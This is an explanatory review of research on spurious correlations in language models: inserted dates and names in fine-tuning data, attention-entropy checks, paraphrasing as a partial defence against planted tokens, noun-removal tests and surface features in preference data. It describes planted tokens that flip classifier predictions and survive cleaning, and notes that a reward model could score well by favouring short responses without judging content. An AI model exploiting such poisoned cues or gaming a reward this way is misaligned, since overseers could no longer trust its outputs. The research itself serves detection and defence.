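A larger model, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, was not safer. It had a gap of 12.3 points with heavy insertion, which means the date raised accuracy on the affected reviews by about 49 points. This result comes from one model and one dataset.

The problem also occurs without LoRA. When the researchers updated all the parameters of five models, the gaps on IMDb ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that removing spurious cues changed many predictions whether the model was fully fine-tuned, fine-tuned with LoRA or only prompted.

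### A warning sign in the attention weights

Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest looking for shortcuts in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation of a text. They calculate the entropy of these weights, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when a few tokens get most of it. In the smallest model, texts from the class with inserted dates had lower entropy than those from the other class, for instance 6.90 against 7.60. They propose that developers investigate a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

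The published examples only weakly support that threshold, because they all compare the same two reviews, and one is much longer. The positive review has about 190 words and punctuation marks, and the negative one about 300. Perfectly even attention over *n* tokens has an entropy of log₂ *n*, which is 7.6 for the first review and 8.2 for the second. The ratio is 92%, which is below the threshold even without a shortcut. Comparing each review with and without the date would avoid this problem, but requires knowing which token to remove.

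### Cleaning the training texts

Grammar correction mostly failed to remove inserted dates and country names, even though they look like mistakes. Across three approaches, eight inserted names and numbers, and two film-review datasets, between 69.5% and 95.1% of the insertions survived. These tools correct errors while keeping the writer's words, so they usually keep a misplaced name.

Paraphrasing with a language model changes more of the text, and how often it removed the inserted tokens varied much more. In one experiment, only 3% to 21% of inserted dates, country names, HTML tags and similar tokens survived. In another, which used names and numbers, some models kept the insertion in about 80% of the texts. The model sometimes treats the inserted word as part of the content. One review with a positive label called a film biography effective but too tepid. With "Argentina" added at the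 end, it was paraphrased as "This biographical movie about Argentina is well-crafted but lacks passion." The word now fits the sentence, so a person checking the data would be less likely to notice it.

Paraphrasing still helped in some cases. A planted token led the classifier to the wrong label on 50.1% of test reviews without paraphrasing and 18.8% with it. A classifier of the same type got about 20% of ordinary reviews wrong, so if these figures include ordinary errors, paraphrasing removed most of the token's effect. But in eight cases that the researchers selected because more than three quarters of the insertions survived paraphrasing, planted tokens still changed 62% to 85% of predictions. The companion paper *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* describes paraphrasing as a partial defence, which seems fair.

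### Shortcuts in prompted models

A prompted model can rely on shortcuts it learned in earlier training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because the researchers could not confirm that those models were trained on the data containing the correlation. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) finds that spurious associations in training text lead to confident factual errors that persist in larger models, though it concerns generated answers rather than classification.

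Models may also pick up spurious cues from examples in the prompt. Mateos Salles found that these cues did not carry over to the model's answers, but tested models that process images together with text.

For classification, the most direct evidence comes from removing words. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight prompted models NLI examples without their nouns. "The dog did not bark at the postman" would become "The did not bark at the", which a person would struggle to compare with a premise. But "not" remains, and in MultiNLI that word is associated with the contradiction label.

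They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 89.3% on MultiNLI, where chance is 33.3%. Its R was 70, which corresponds to about 72.5% accuracy without any nouns. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers corrected for its tendency to give one answer to damaged text before calculating R. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI examples without nouns, and the correction raised its R from 22 to 49.

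The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. The same models kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. Size made little difference, since OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters had an R of 68 on MultiNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, but this result comes from one model and 400 examples per task.

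### Shortcuts or memorised test data

MultiNLI dates from 2018 and is widely available online, so a model might recognise a damaged example because it saw the original in pretraining. To check for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found text from 21% of the MultiNLI premises but over 70% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI. If exposure protected a model, it should have done better on ANLI. Examples whose premises appeared in the data were also no more robust than the others.

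The researchers then made 368 new examples, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, imitating MultiNLI in 168 examples and avoiding its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, in 148. The other 52 examples paired sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers checked the labels.

None of the eight models could have memorised these examples. If memory explained the results on MultiNLI, the advantage should disappear on new text in either style, but if stylistic cues explained them, it should remain in the MultiNLI style and shrink in the cue-free style. The researchers also kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and other function words that carry the cues. The table gives R for each combination.

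| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
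| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

Every model did better in the MultiNLI style when nouns were removed, but when function words were removed, all seven models tested did worse in that style than in the other. Memorisation cannot explain either result, and the reversal would be expected if the function words had been helping the models.

With about 150 examples per style, sampling error could account for the smaller differences, such as 53 against 49. The eight models also saw the same examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across eight separate experiments would be. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the styles differ in more than their cues. The new examples cannot rule out that some models have memorised parts of MultiNLI. On the original benchmark, the hosted models did not consistently do better on damaged examples when a simple classifier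 could guess the label from the hypothesis.

The experiment shows that the models can use these cues when little other text is left, but not that they depend on them in intact text. On complete examples without the cues, all eight models scored 93% to 98%, so they can evidently make the inference without them. They differ clearly from a fine-tuned model whose accuracy falls to 50% when its spurious token no longer predicts the label.

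A model that still performs well after words are removed from its input is not necessarily using a shortcut either. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage without the evidence passage, probably because they had already learned many of the answers.

### Training on preferred answers

Developers usually train a language model further before release so that it gives useful responses. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three methods for this further training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad.

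The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. The table shows accuracy averaged across the three model sizes for five of the nine patterns, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
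| Maths: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: answers never come from its beginning | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage: the correct response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

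The patterns closest to a spurious token, the common words and the date, did almost no harm, but they were in the model's responses rather than its input. A correct answer with a needless date added still gets credit, so the test would miss this habit. The largest loss came from teaching models to respond "no answer", which is a more drastic fault in the data than a stray token. The largest model was no safer here. Supervised accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0% for the model with 70 billion parameters, and from 44.2% to 12.2% for the one with 3 billion.

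Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task. The comparison is not quite even, because supervised training made three passes through the data, compared with one for DPO and KTO, and used a learning rate four to seven times as high. The preference methods' results may have changed less between 10% and 90% because training altered the model less.

### Surface features of preferred responses

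Preference data can also contain spurious correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery and statistical steps of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses. Each example has a prompt with chosen and rejected responses, and the table lists some features that were more common in one of these two groups.

| Part of the benchmark | Feature of the response | More common in | Odds ratio |
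|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Factuality | section headings | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |

In the safety part, the odds ratio reached 161 for refusals of prompts involving personal information. In a sixth part, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features passed the statistical test.

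Shuieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training mainly taught models to write longer responses, but in RewardBench2 the longer responses were more often rejected. A reward model could therefore gain points on these examples by favouring shorter responses, without judging their content, and would lose points by favouring longer ones.

Some of these features may be partly genuine. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and refusals tend to include apologies. The apology is a better candidate for a spurious token, since a blunt refusal can be just as safe. These features are only known to be correlations in the data, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on them. A developer could check whether a particular model uses the apology by deleting it from a refusal and comparing the scores with and without it.
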